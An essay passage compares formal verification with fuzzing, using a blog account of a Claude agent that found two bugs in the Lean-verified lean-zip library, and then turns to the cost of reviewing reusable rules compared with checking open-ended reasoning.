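kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told it to look for faults. About 106 million runs over some 19 hours exposed two.

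The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The header of a 156-byte file can give the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure and crashed, whereas the ordinary unzip program compares the figure with the size of the file. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so nobody had tried to prove it correct.

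The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but it calculated the sum with 64-bit numbers, which restart from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when someone proposed a fix. It is separate from the kernel faults described earlier. The kernel could have checked every proof correctly without revealing this fault, because the proofs assumed that the runtime worked.

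The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. kirancodes.me treats this as a success for verification, but Lean's type checker, which restricts the operations a program can perform on each kind of data, is probably responsible for much of it. The archive reader had no theorems proved about it and still had no memory errors of its own. The fuzzing tools were designed mainly to detect crashes and memory misuse, so they were a weak test of whether decompression returned the right data.

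lean-zip thus allows a limited comparison of methods on one program. It had passed an ordinary test suite, Lean's type checker and its proofs, and fuzzing still found two faults. Fuzzing could find them because it ran the whole program, including the parts that the proofs left out or took for granted. But even 106 million runs cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while the main theorem covers all inputs under a gigabyte. What this comparison can't show is how many mistakes the tests, types and proofs had each exposed while the AI was still writing the code.

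Similar results from other projects suggest that lean-zip isn't a fluke. According to kirancodes.me, when Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found faults in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimization stages. Proofs can also expose faults in existing software. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that an automated system produced over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

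Developers can combine formal verification with ordinary tests. *AxDafny* (2026) describes running verified programs on tests with time limits, which can catch a program that is correct but too slow. Such tests may also expose a weak specification. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires sorted output, but it would fail a test on a non-empty list.

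### Reviewing once

A company that spends several hours on its refund rules can use them for thousands of customers, so the time spent per answer is very small. Once someone adds the exception for denied boarding, the service can apply it to every later question. But if the reviewers miss a mistake, it affects every customer it applies to until someone notices.

Fixing the rules in advance also makes the check partly independent of the answer. The refund rules exist before the chatbot answers, whereas VeriCoT prompts a model for premises that would support a step it has already written. A model must still translate the customer's situation for each answer, and it can make mistakes. Verified code doesn't need this translation, because the proof applies to the program itself and covers every run, as long as the runtime and hardware work correctly.

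Much less can be reused when checking open-ended reasoning. A legal opinion, a medical argument and a newspaper column each rest on different premises, many of which appear only after the author starts writing. A reviewer has to check the premises of each new argument, and correcting them rarely helps with the next one.
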